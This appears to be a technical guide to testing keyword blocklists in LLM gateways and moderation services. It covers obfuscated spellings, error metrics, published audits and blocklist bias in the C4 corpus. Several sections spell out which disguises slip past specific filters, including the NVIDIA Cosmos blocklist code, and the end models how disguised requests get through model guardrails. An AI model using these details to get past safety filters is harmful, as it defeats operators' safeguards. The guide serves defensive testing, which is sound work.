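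Every test also needs the plain word "banana" as a control. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, loads its keyword categories from files. If it rejects a file's path, it writes a line in the startup log and runs the category with no rules. An operator who expected "b4nana" and "bananaquit" to pass, and tested only those two, would wrongly conclude that the filter worked.

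The test text can also change before it reaches the filter. A phone may capitalise the first word of a message, and a web form may strip invisible characters. When a result makes no sense, it helps to print the character codes the filter received.

Some products let an operator test a filter on a live service without blocking anyone. LiteLLM has a mode that only logs matches. In Amazon Bedrock, an operator can set a word's action to NONE, so that the filter reports matches but does not act on them, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*.

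### Five pipelines and seven texts

The procedure gives the following predictions for the entry "banana" under five pipelines:

- **Exact** compares whole words as the user typed them.
- **Any case** folds case, then compares whole words.
- **Substring** folds case and accepts the entry anywhere in the text.
- **Lemmatized** folds case, replaces each word with its dictionary form, then compares whole words.
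- **Normalised, approximate** folds case, replaces look-alike letters and the digit 4 with Latin letters, then accepts any word within one edit of the entry.

| Text | Exact | Any case | Substring | Lemmatized | Normalised, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANANA | missed | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| bananas | missed | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| b4nana | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |
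| b a n a n a | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| bаnana (one Cyrillic а) | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| bananaquit | passes, correctly | passes, correctly | blocked, wrongly | passes, correctly | passes, correctly |
| bandana | passes, correctly | passes, correctly | passes, correctly | passes, correctly | blocked, wrongly |

All five pipelines miss the spaced letters because none joins neighbouring word tokens. The last one catches the most variants, four out of five, but also blocks the bandana.

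The substring and lemmatized filters differ only on the harmless word "bananaquit". An operator who tested only variants of the blocked word would see no difference between the two filters. The harmless words in a test set are therefore as informative as the disguised ones.

An operator who doesn't know which of the five filters a product uses can find out by testing four texts: "BANANA", "bananas", "bananaquit" and "b4nana". Three texts are never enough. Only "BANANA" separates the exact filter from the any-case filter, only "bananas" separates the any-case filter from the lemmatized one, and only "bananaquit" separates the lemmatized filter from the substring one. The lemmatized and approximate filters give the same results on all three, so the operator also needs "b4nana".

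The last column would stay the same if somebody accidentally deleted the digit and look-alike tables, because "b4nana" and the Cyrillic spelling are each one replacement away from "banana" and the filter would still catch them. The spelling "b4n4na" is a better test of the digit rule, because it is two edits away and the filter can catch it only by changing each 4 to an "a". A spelling with two Cyrillic letters tests the look-alike table in the same way.

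### When one result has several explanations

A filter that catches "bananas" might use substring matching, a stemmer, a lexicon or approximate matching, or it might have "bananas" on its list. If the operator checks the list and the word isn't there, four tests can separate the other explanations. The tests assume whole-word matching except in the substring column, and at most one edit for approximate matching.

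| Entry and text | Substring | Porter stemmer | Lexicon | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana, "bananaquit" | match | no match | no match | no match |
| university, "universe" | no match | match | no match | no match |
| loaf, "loaves" | no match | no match | match | no match |
| banana, "bandana" | no match | no match | no match | match |

Each text matches under only one of the four methods. If two texts match, the filter probably combines two methods, and the operator has to find out which runs first.

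Sometimes a different entry causes the match, so step 5 includes recording which entry matched. "I ate a BANANA" might match an entry for "ate" that somebody added by mistake. Using the same sentence for both texts of a pair exposes this, because the supposedly harmless text gets blocked too.

### The code of the Cosmos blocklist

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a description of the Cosmos blocklist as "a lemmatized and whole-word keyword search", but the code does something more complicated. An operator with only this phrase would predict the results in the lemmatized column and expect the filter to miss "b4nana" and allow "bandana".

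A copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, carries a copyright notice from NVIDIA (2025). It first converts the text with a function called `to_ascii`, then runs three checks and stops at the first match:

1. It compares the text with a list called "custom", using a software library that recognises character variants.
2. It replaces each word with its dictionary form and makes the same comparison again.
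3. It compares the unlemmatized text with a separate list called "exact_match", first as whole words and then approximately.

It makes sense to check the original text before the lemmatized one, because the program doesn't lemmatize the blocklist entries. Lemmatizing changes every "bananas" in the text to "banana", so an entry for "bananas" can match only in the original text. That entry still misses the singular "banana".

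#### Character variants and joined words

The source code on Purlin's *Better Profanity* shows that the library, better_profanity, lists the characters that may stand for each letter. An "a" in an entry matches "a", "@", "4" or an asterisk, so "banana" again has 64 spellings, not counting capitals. According to PyPI's *better_profanity*, the library's own list of 320 words expands to 181,590 spellings this way, an average of about 567 per word.

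The table lets an "i" in an entry match an "l" in the text, but not the reverse. The entry "mail" therefore also blocks "mall". This kind of false positive is one reason to have a list of allowed words.

The library joins each word with the words after it and checks the result, so it catches "ba nana" but also blocks "please ban Ana", as the token-joining filter described earlier does. To decide how many following words to try, it counts the separators, such as spaces, in each blocklist entry and uses the highest count. Catching "b a n a n a" requires joining the first letter with the five after it, so the blocklist must contain an entry with at least five separators, such as a six-word phrase. Adding a long, unrelated phrase can therefore change whether the filter catches "b a n a n a". An operator who tests a short list and then loads the full one might miss this.

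According to the library's PyPI page, adding any extra character to a word also gets it past the library. "Bannana" and "bananaa" both pass the first two checks.

#### Capitals and verbs in the lemmatizer

The code finds dictionary forms with the WordNet lemmatizer from NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The lemmatizer looks up each word as written in a lowercase dictionary, so it reduces "bananas" to "banana" but leaves "Bananas" and "BANANAS" unchanged. The blocklist code ignores case only when it compares words, after lemmatizing, so the plural should pass the filter whenever it starts a sentence, unless `to_ascii` also converts text to lowercase. This prediction is based on the order of the steps, and one test could check it. Lowercasing the text before lemmatizing would fix the problem.

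The lemmatizer also treats every word as a noun unless the program specifies another part of speech, which this one doesn't. It reduces "peels" to "peel" but leaves "peeled" unchanged, so the entry "run" won't catch "ran".

#### What half a letter means in the approximate check

The last check accepts a word that is similar enough to an entry. It uses a ratio from Python's standard library:

ratio = 2M / (length of entry + length of text word)

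M is the number of characters in the stretches that the program finds in both words. For an entry of n characters, the ratio must be at least (n − 0.5)/n, which is 0.917 for "banana". The program skips this check for entries shorter than four characters.

NVIDIA's comment in the code describes the 0.5 as the maximum allowed difference in characters. Half a character sounds like no tolerance at all, but the effect depends on the kind of change:

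| Change to "banana" | Example | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter added | bannana | 12/13 = 0.923 | caught |
| One letter removed | bnana | 10/11 = 0.909 | missed |
| One letter replaced | b4nana | 10/12 = 0.833 | missed |
| Two letters added | bannanas | 12/14 = 0.857 | missed |

This pattern holds for any entry long enough to reach the check. With one added letter, the ratio is 1 − 1/(2n + 1), which is always just above the threshold of 1 − 1/(2n). With one letter removed, it is at most 1 − 1/(2n − 1), which is always just below. The only change the check accepts is therefore one added character. Rare exceptions occur in repetitive words, such as "banbana", where the program aligns the wrong stretches.

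If a swap of two neighbouring letters counts as one edit, 337 strings are one edit from "banana", and 176 of them have an added letter. The check catches all 176 except "banbana", but it misses the 161 strings made by replacing a letter (150), removing one (6) or swapping two (5). The strings it catches include the ordinary word "bandana". Short entries produce more false matches, and an entry for "cart" would block "chart" and "carat". If an operator raised the setting from 0.5 to 1, the check would also catch "b4nana", but it would match words with two added letters too.

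#### The predictions for both lists

Because the two lists go through different checks, the result depends on which of them contains "banana".

| Text | "banana" on the custom list | "banana" on the exact_match list |
|---|---|---|
| BANANA | caught | caught |
| bananas | caught, by the lemmatizer | caught, as one added letter |
| Bananas | missed | caught |
| bannana | missed | caught |
| b4nana | caught | missed |
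| b4nanas | missed | missed |
| ba nana | caught | missed |
| b a n a n a | depends on the other entries | missed |
| bаnana (one Cyrillic а) | depends on `to_ascii` | depends on `to_ascii` |
| bananaquit | passes, correctly | passes, correctly |
| bandana | passes, correctly | blocked, wrongly |

Testing one feature at a time doesn't show whether a filter catches combinations. The custom list catches "b4nana" and "bananas" but misses "b4nanas", because the lemmatizer doesn't recognise the word and leaves the "s" in place, so the library compares seven characters with six. Once the pairs have confirmed the individual steps, it's worth testing a few combinations of features that separate steps handle.

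For the Cyrillic spelling, the prediction depends on `to_ascii`, which is defined in a separate file. Judging by its name, the function could replace "а" with the Latin "a", delete it, or put a space in its place. Only the first leads to a match. Deletion leaves "bnana", which misses the approximate check's threshold by less than 0.01. A space leaves "b nana", which becomes "bnana" when the two parts are joined. An operator should read the function before testing, or write "unknown" as the prediction and use the test to find out.

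The list of allowed words applies only to the first two checks. If "banana" is on the exact_match list and the filter blocks "bandana", adding "bandana" to the allowed words will have no effect. The operator has to move "banana" to the custom list or change the tolerance.

The code can also fail with an error instead of catching or missing a word. To exempt allowed words, it splits the original text and the censored copy at spaces and matches their words by position. When the library joins "ba" and "nana", it replaces both with a single row of asterisks, so the copy is one word shorter. If the prompt ends with an allowed word, such as "bandana", the code tries to write to a position that doesn't exist, which raises an error in Python. Whether the service then refuses the prompt, accepts it or stops depends on the code around the filter.

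Testing the whole Cosmos service can give misleading results about the blocklist, because a language model expands the user's prompt and the blocklist checks the expanded version too. If the model changes "bannana" to "banana", the filter catches the word in the expanded prompt after missing it in the original. NVIDIA states that users can't disable the guardrail in the video pipeline, but the blocklist code has its own command-line option, so an operator can run a prompt through the blocklist alone. The resulting message shows whether the blocklist found a censored word, an exact match or a partial match, which is most of the information needed for step 5.

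### Bedrock, Azure and LiteLLM

For the next three products the predictions have to come from documentation, and it leaves more cells blank.

AWS describes the Bedrock word filter as blocking words and phrases by "exact match" in both prompts and answers. The operator can add up to 10,000 items of at most three words each. AWS doesn't define "exact match" on its page about the filter, or mention capitals, word boundaries, plurals or character normalisation there.

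An operator can't determine any of these points from the term alone. Stream uses "exact words" for a comparison that ignores case, and the Cosmos list named "exact_match" accepts an extra letter. On Bedrock, the phrase could describe the exact or the any-case column above, or perhaps the substring column. Testing "BANANA" and "bananaquit" would show which column applies. The operator should test both prompts and answers, since filtering can be switched on separately for each.

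If Bedrock does not normalise characters, the limit of 10,000 items becomes a practical problem, because an operator who listed all 64 spellings of each six-letter word like "banana" would fill the list with 156 words. AWS also maintains a separate profanity list, which it updates continually, so a text that passed last month may fail today even if the operator changed nothing.

Microsoft describes the blocklists in Azure AI Content Safety, its moderation service, as a way to supplement the service's classifiers with specific terms and phrases. Its resource reference for a related kind of Azure blocklist lists two settings for an item, the pattern and whether that pattern is a regular expression. Microsoft explains the pattern only as "Pattern to match against". This is nearly enough for a regular expression, because the operator writes most of the rule and mainly has to find out whether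 matching ignores case. For an ordinary term, it doesn't specify whether "banana" matches "bananas" or "bananaquit".

In a sample response from Microsoft, the service returns the text of the matching blocklist entry, "bleed", along with classifier scores for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. The operator has to record the blocklist result separately, because a text can also fail on a classifier score.

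A blocklist test proves little if the text is badly chosen. *Custom Blocklists with Azure Content Safety*, a tutorial on Mozilla.ai's documentation site, checks the 1908 novel *Anne of Green Gables* against a list of recent teenage slang and finds no matches, as expected. A clean result on text without the listed words can't reveal misses. It could reveal something about false positives if the list included a short term such as "sus", which a substring filter would find in "suspense" and "Jesus". With only long terms, a substring filter and a whole-word filter would both pass the novel.

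LiteLLM publishes a fuller rule, at least for its ready-made categories. The filter ignores case, matches single words at word boundaries, and matches phrases of several words as substrings. An operator who adds a word to a single-word entry to make it more specific therefore also removes the requirement that a match start and end at word boundaries. The entry "banana" misses "bananas", but the entry "ripe banana" catches both "ripe bananas" and "stripe bananas".

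The matching rule for keywords that operators add themselves is less clear. In LiteLLM's example, the keyword "blue" blocks "hi blue", which is true under every column of the table. Several of its sample keywords contain underscores, such as "internal_api". If custom keywords also use word boundaries, and an underscore counts as part of a word, "internal_api" would miss "internal_api_v2". A substring filter would catch it, so testing the keyword on "internal_api_v2" would show which rule applies to names like these.

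A category can also contain exceptions. LiteLLM doesn't specify whether an exception exempts only the matching phrase or the whole message. An operator can find out by setting "banana" as the keyword and "Banana Republic" as the exception, then testing "Banana Republic sells no banana". If the message passes, the exception exempts both uses of the word. Each keyword also has a severity, and the default threshold is medium, so a keyword marked "low" won't block anything until the operator lowers the threshold.

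Predictions are least certain for streamed answers, which LiteLLM can check chunk by chunk as they arrive. If a model writes "banana" as two subword tokens, "ban" may arrive in one chunk and "ana" in the next, and neither contains the keyword. The filter would catch the word only if it kept the end of the previous chunk and joined it to the new one. LiteLLM doesn't describe this step, but according to its example, the filter masks e-mail addresses in a stream. An address rarely arrives in one chunk, so some joining seems likely. An operator can find out by running the same answer through the streaming check and the check that waits for the complete answer.

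| Product | Documented rule | Left open | Texts to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | exact match, up to three words | case, word boundaries, normalisation | BANANA, bananaquit |
| Azure | term, phrase or regular expression | how an ordinary term matches | bananas, bananaquit |
| LiteLLM categories | any case; whole words, but phrases as substrings | normalisation, effect of exceptions, joining of chunks | b4nana, a word split between chunks |
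| LiteLLM custom keywords | none beyond the "blue" example | case, word boundaries, normalisation | BANANA, internal_api_v2 |

Short documentation can settle most of this. Stream says that its word lists match exact words in any case and ignore adjacent punctuation, so "Dogs, are great" matches when "dogs" is on the list. That fills several cells of the table. But Stream also says that punctuation is ignored "but partial word matches are not", which could mean either that partial matches count or that they don't. Stating whether "doghouse" matches would settle it, because "house" is also on Stream's sample list.

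### The HERMES.md billing bug

Sometimes a filter has neither code nor documentation to consult, and people have to work out the rule from results, as with "Microslop" on Discord. In April 2026, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reported that a file name in its input caused Anthropic to charge requests as extra usage when the user's monthly subscription should have covered them. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, put the overcharge at $200.

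This was a billing trigger and not a content filter, since it didn't block anything. But it searched text for a string, so the same reasoning applies. The user had tested four strings:

| String in the input | Charged as extra usage | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| HERMES.md | yes | |
| hermes.md | no | a rule that ignores case |
| HERMES | no | the name alone as the trigger |
| HERMES.txt | no | the name with any file extension |

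These are good test strings because each of the other three differs from "HERMES.md" in one feature. Together, the results suggest that the filter does a case-sensitive search for the file name.

They don't quite establish what the entry was. If the program looked for one fixed string anywhere in the text, that string had to occur in "HERMES.md" and in none of the other three, so it must contain at least "S.m". It could start at any of the six capitals and end at the "m" or the "d", which leaves twelve candidates. The shortest ones are implausible because "AGENTS.md", a common name for a file of instructions to coding assistants, contains "S.md", so a trigger that short would have affected far more people. The full name is by far the most likely candidate.

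The four results also fit both whole-word and substring matching. Testing "OLDHERMES.md" would have shown which one the filter uses. Testing "HERMES-md" would have checked for a common programming mistake, which is to leave the full stop unescaped in a regular expression, where it matches any character. Only the string varied, so the filter may also require something that was true in all four tests, such as the string's position in the input.

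Anthropic's explanation is consistent with a string search but doesn't describe the rule. A commenter in the Hacker News thread quotes a reply that called the problem "a bug with the 3rd party harness detection" and with how Claude Code copies the status of Git, a program that tracks changes to code, into the model's instructions. A harness is a program that operates the model on the user's behalf. Other commenters say that Hermes is one and that Anthropic wants Hermes users to pay by the token instead of using a subscription. If so, the detector treated a file name in a user's project as evidence of which program had sent the request. This is a familiar kind of false positive, in which the string was present but didn't show that Hermes was in use.

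Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts on Hacker News as trq_, wrote that everyone affected would get a full refund and credits worth another month's subscription. He added that Anthropic's support process "wasn't set up to route a complex bug like this to engineering". Support had earlier told the user that Anthropic could not compensate customers for technical errors in billing, according to a commenter who quotes the message.

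## Measuring errors on realistic text

In the comparison of five pipelines, the one with look-alike tables and approximate matching caught four of the five altered forms of "banana". This isn't an 80 per cent catch rate, because error rates depend on how often people write each form, which an invented table doesn't show. With the same filter, adding three more Cyrillic spellings to the test would raise the score to seven out of eight, and adding three spaced spellings instead would lower it to four out of eight.

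The same caution applies to much larger test sets that are deliberately difficult. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that, on such a set, 73 per cent of the texts a pattern-based filter blocked were violations, and the filter found 69 per cent of all violations. According to the paper, these figures should not be read as rates for live traffic, because measuring those would require a separate, representative sample.

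### What a test set needs

The main part of a test set is a random sample of the service's own messages, in all the languages its users write. People should label each message as acceptable or not before they see the filter's decision. Only this sample shows how often the filter blocks ordinary users by mistake.

A random sample will contain few disguised words, so the operator has to collect those separately, from moderators' notes, user complaints and the filter's log. If the filter blocks a message and the same user sends a nearly identical one a minute later, the difference is often a disguise, as when people on Microsoft's server went from "Microslop" to "Microsl0p". Most forms collected this way have already got past the current filter, so the operator can't use them to measure its catch rate, but can use them to test whether a proposed change would help, especially if the operator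 records how often each form occurs.

The test set also needs acceptable texts that resemble blocked ones, such as "bandana", "bananaquit" and questions about Banana Republic. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers, contains acceptable sentences that each differ slightly from a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". The operator should report results on these acceptable texts separately, because they are much rarer in real traffic than in the test.

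Finally, the test messages must not be ones used to improve the filter. In *FLAME*, Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025) describe a moderation system that compares normalised words and short phrases with a blocklist. They deleted every blocklist item that blocked any of 20,000 harmless messages. The filter therefore makes no mistakes on those messages, so the researchers measured its errors on a different collection.

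### Precision, recall and false positive rate

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 1 in 1,000 is a violation, and its filter produces these counts:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall, the share of violations blocked, is 90/100, or 90 per cent. Precision, the share of blocked messages that are violations, is 90/1,089, or 8.3 per cent. The false positive rate, the share of acceptable messages blocked, is 999/99,900, or 1 per cent.

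People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of blocks that are wrong. In this example the filter blocks only 1 per cent of acceptable messages, yet about eleven of every twelve messages it blocks are acceptable. This happens because acceptable messages so outnumber violations that 1 per cent of the acceptable messages is more than the 90 per cent of violations the filter catches.

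If p is the share of messages that are violations, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The next table applies this formula to the example filter and to FLAME. Bakulin and colleagues tested FLAME on 9,178 messages, 54 per cent of which were violations. They measured a recall of 90.9 per cent, a false positive rate of 1.38 per cent and a precision of 98.7 per cent.

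| Share of messages that are violations | Precision at 90% recall, 1% false positive rate | Precision at FLAME's measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 40.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.7% |

FLAME's 98.7 per cent is correct for its test collection, but it would hold in actual use only if more than half of all messages were violations. Programs that detect other rare things have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models detect faulty citations, and one model's precision was 4.0 per cent when 2 per cent of the citations were faulty.

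Rewriting the formula as odds shows what an operator can do about this:

correct blocks / wrongful blocks = p/(1 − p) × R/F

The operator can't choose p, so they can raise precision only by increasing the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. In the example, raising recall from 90 to 100 per cent would increase precision only from 8.3 to 9.1 per cent, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would increase it to 47 per cent. Deleting one entry that matches a common harmless word may therefore raise precision more than adding a hundred spellings.

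The operator can find such entries by calculating precision separately for each one, since an average can hide large differences. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a classifier that sorted reports of AI incidents into categories had a precision of 93 per cent for two categories and 13 per cent for another.

### Finding the violations that passed

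An operator can measure precision by labelling only a few hundred blocked messages. Measuring recall also requires the number of violations that passed the filter. In the worked example, these are 10 of 98,911 messages, so somebody who labelled a random sample of 1,000 passed messages would most likely find none and might conclude that recall was perfect.

Measuring errors properly on realistic text takes a large labelled sample, as Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) show in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They sampled from the 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, and three people labelled each of 540,000 tweets. On average across eight languages, 0.29 per cent were hateful and 0.025 per cent were violent hate speech, so a random sample of a thousand would contain about three hateful tweets.

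Few operators can label half a million messages. They can reduce the labelling by running a much looser filter over the messages that the original filter passed, labelling many of those the looser filter flags and a smaller random sample of the rest, and weighting each group by its real size. The estimate of recall will still be rough, because a single violation in the smaller sample represents thousands of unlabelled messages.

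### Wrongful blocks in a session

Users experience whole conversations, and one wrongful block can spoil a conversation even if the filter handled every other message correctly. If r is the false positive rate, an acceptable message passes with probability 1 − r. If the checks are independent, t of them all pass with probability (1 − r)ᵗ. The chance of at least one wrongful block is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

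At r = 1 per cent, 4.9 per cent of sessions with five checks and about 9.6 per cent of those with ten would contain a wrongful block. A service that filters both the user's messages and the model's answers reaches ten checks after five exchanges. If a keyword filter wrongly blocked 5 per cent of messages, which is the limit the Chinese standard sets for a model's wrongful refusals, 40 per cent of sessions with ten checks would contain a wrongful block.

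With r = 1 per cent and t = 300, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one mistake. A filter that makes no mistakes on 300 acceptable messages therefore probably has a false positive rate below 1 per cent, but 300 messages are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.9 per cent from zero.

When Bakulin and colleagues deployed FLAME, they found that the share of sessions with a false positive was about 1.8 times the false positive rate per message. At their initial rate of 1 per cent, that is roughly 1.8 per cent of sessions, well below the 4.9 or 9.6 per cent given by the formula. They attribute the difference to real users mostly asking safe questions, which the filter rarely mistakes for violations.

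Clustering may be another reason. Suppose 1,000 sessions have ten checks each and the filter makes 100 mistakes. If the mistakes fall at random, they affect about 96 sessions. But a customer who asks about a Banana Republic shirt will probably name the shop several times. If each affected customer is blocked five times, the same 100 mistakes affect only 20 customers. The formula then overestimates how many customers are affected and underestimates how often each is blocked, which matters if the service suspends accounts after repeated matches. Counting affected sessions in the log avoids the assumption of independence.

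Wrongful blocks also harm the operator. *TWGuard* (2026) reports that false positives in its developers' own deployment made the service worse to use and raised maintenance costs.

### HateCheck's spelling tests

HateCheck contains 3,728 short test sentences in 29 groups, five of which contain hateful statements with altered spelling. Around the start of 2021, Röttger and colleagues ran it on four systems. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model, each trained on a different collection of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. PubNub, a software vendor, describes SiftNinja as a "simple, yet powerful profanity filter" on its page *Two Hat Profanity Filtering and Content Moderation*.

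The table gives the share of hateful sentences that each system flagged. The first row, with normal spelling, is for comparison.

| Test | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred, normal spelling | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9% | 58.6% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Letters missing | 59.3% | 47.9% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
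| Spaces between words missing | 68.1% | 51.1% | 80.1% | 13.5% |
| Spaces added inside words | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 48.0% | 43.9% | 68.2% | 16.2% |

The altered spellings clearly lowered the three learned classifiers' scores. SiftNinja scored lowest in every row, but spelling can't be the main reason, because it also missed 92 per cent of the normally spelled sentences in the first row. It did slightly better on four of the altered groups, presumably because those sentences contain other words it detects. Without the first row, a reader would wrongly attribute most of SiftNinja's misses to the altered spellings.

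Neither Röttger and colleagues nor PubNub describes how SiftNinja works, but one result suggests that it uses a word list. HateCheck includes 81 sentences in which members of a group use one of five slurs for themselves without hatred. SiftNinja flagged every sentence containing any of four slurs and none containing the fifth, so its decisions on these sentences depended entirely on which slur was present.

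HateCheck's overall scores do not show how well a filter performs on real traffic. SiftNinja classified 33 per cent of the HateCheck sentences correctly. A program that flagged nothing would have scored 31 per cent, the share of sentences that are acceptable, but it would classify 99.7 per cent of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues labelled correctly. Röttger and colleagues present HateCheck as a complement to tests on real hate speech, since a good result shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness.

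A test of altered spellings also has to suit the script. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted the spellings for Arabic and Mandarin, where swapping a Latin letter for a digit makes no sense.

### Audits of moderation services since 2024

The HateCheck figures are nearly six years old, and current services do better on some of these tests. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of hateful and acceptable texts. The false positive rate of each service varied greatly with the collection:

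| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

Perspective wrongly flagged 1 in 83 acceptable texts from ToxiGen, a set of sentences written by a language model, and 2 in 5 from HateXplain, a set of short posts written by people. A false positive rate depends on both the filter and the text, so copying either figure into the session formula would give a meaningless answer. The operator has to measure the rate on the service's own messages.

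Hartmann and colleagues also read 1,086 of the hateful texts that the services had missed and sorted them by probable cause. Altered spelling accounted for 0 to 3 per cent of each service's misses, while hatred expressed without any slur or open insult accounted for 19 to 28 per cent. This suggests that altered spelling was a minor problem in these collections. The collections may have contained very few disguised words, though, so the result doesn't show that the services catch most of them.

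In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch, by sending messages to channels that only they could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22 per cent of the hateful messages. Of all the messages it flagged, 56 per cent were hateful, on a test set with a far higher share of hateful messages than an ordinary chat.

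AutoMod uses machine learning, but several of its results resemble those of a blocklist. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod caught all 110 of the edited messages. They also had a language model write harmless sentences, some educational and some supportive, built around 20 sensitive expressions. AutoMod flagged 89.5 per cent of these at a moderate setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses.

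For the spelling test, the researchers chose 50 sensitive expressions and altered each in six ways. AutoMod caught all 50 unaltered expressions but only 4 per cent after some of the alterations. For a few very common slurs, it caught every altered form except the reversed one. Unlike HateCheck, this test compares the same expressions with and without the change, so the fall from 100 to 4 per cent is due to the spelling. The 4 per cent figure isn't an error rate for Twitch, because a language model invented the alterations and nobody counted how often viewers use them.

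In the audit, some messages appeared neither in the chat nor among those AutoMod had held back. Most of them contained particular slurs, and the researchers suspect that a site-wide blocklist had removed them first. Fifty-five per cent of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender went missing this way, so measured recall can change a great deal depending on whether the auditor counts missing messages as caught.

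Newer systems, which apply a written policy to each message, still do not reliably judge words that have both hateful and friendly uses. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the groups concerned had labelled each post. No model agreed reliably with those labels, and all did worst on slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed. Adding definitions of hateful and reclaimed use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

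All these audits used texts that somebody had selected. On their representative sample, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which a classifier had both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a general language model, did no better. Most of the false positives were rude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group.

The classifiers did rank the tweets usefully. About half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2 per cent with the highest scores. Because only 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, automatically blocking that top 3.2 per cent would have a precision of roughly 4.5 per cent, but human reviewers could start there and find far more hateful tweets than in a random sample. A plain blocklist gives no score to rank by, but an operator who has measured the precision of each entry can let the reliable entries block messages and send matches on the others to a reviewer.

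### The C4 corpus

A filter's average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. The best-known evidence comes from C4, a collection of English web pages that Google used to train language models such as T5. C4's makers started with a copy of part of the web from April 2019 and discarded every page that contained any word on a public blocklist, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words.

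Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without the blocklist and examined the pages it had removed. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, 31 per cent belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The remaining 69 per cent aren't all false positives, because the list was also meant to remove hateful and obscene pages. But when the researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

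They also used a statistical model to estimate the variety of English on each page:

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The model classified the language of each page, not the identity of its author. It was trained on tweets, so it may partly have sorted web pages by how informal or profane they were. That would exaggerate the gap, but a difference of 42 to 6 per cent is hard to explain by that alone. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to clean web text for training.

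The percentages don't apply to a filter on users' messages, partly because of differences in text length. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8 per cent, but those pages contained 21 per cent of the words. They averaged about 1,400 words, compared with about 430 for the remaining pages. A longer text has more chances to contain a listed word. If 1 word in 10,000 matches by accident, the filter will block 0.2 per cent of 20-word messages and 13 per cent of 1,400-word documents. A long report pasted into a chatbot is about as likely to be blocked as a web page of the same length.

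A message filter blocks a person's message directly, though the person may be able to rephrase it. Removing pages from training data affects people indirectly, because Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on the remaining pages to work less well for people whose language is missing from those pages.

The unequal effect of a word list does carry over, because it comes from differences in how people use the listed words. Suppose 5 per cent of users speak a dialect that includes a listed word, and a filter wrongly blocks 10.5 per cent of their acceptable messages but only 0.5 per cent of everyone else's. If everyone writes equally often, the overall false positive rate is 1 per cent. By the session formula, a wrongful block would occur in about 67 per cent of the smaller group's ten-check sessions, compared with 5 per cent of the larger group's. An operator can detect this difference only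 by calculating the rate separately for each language or dialect, with enough labelled messages from the smaller groups to measure it.

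## When preprocessing does not predict the outcome

A prediction table can show that a filter will miss "b4nana", but not whether the user will get an answer about bananas. In a language model service, a disguised request succeeds only if the filter misses it, the model understands it and complies, and no later check stops the answer. The input filter's preprocessing affects only the first of these conditions.

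### A chain of four conditions

Suppose an assistant must not discuss bananas and receives 1,000 requests that disguise the word. Here are invented probabilities for each condition:

| Condition | Probability | Requests left |
|---|---|---|
| The input filter misses the word | 0.6 | 600 |
| The model understands it | 0.7 | 420 |
| The model complies | 0.2 | 84 |
| No later check stops the answer | 0.3 | 25 |

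The chance of success is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0252, or about 2.5 per cent. For every request that succeeds, the filter misses about 24.

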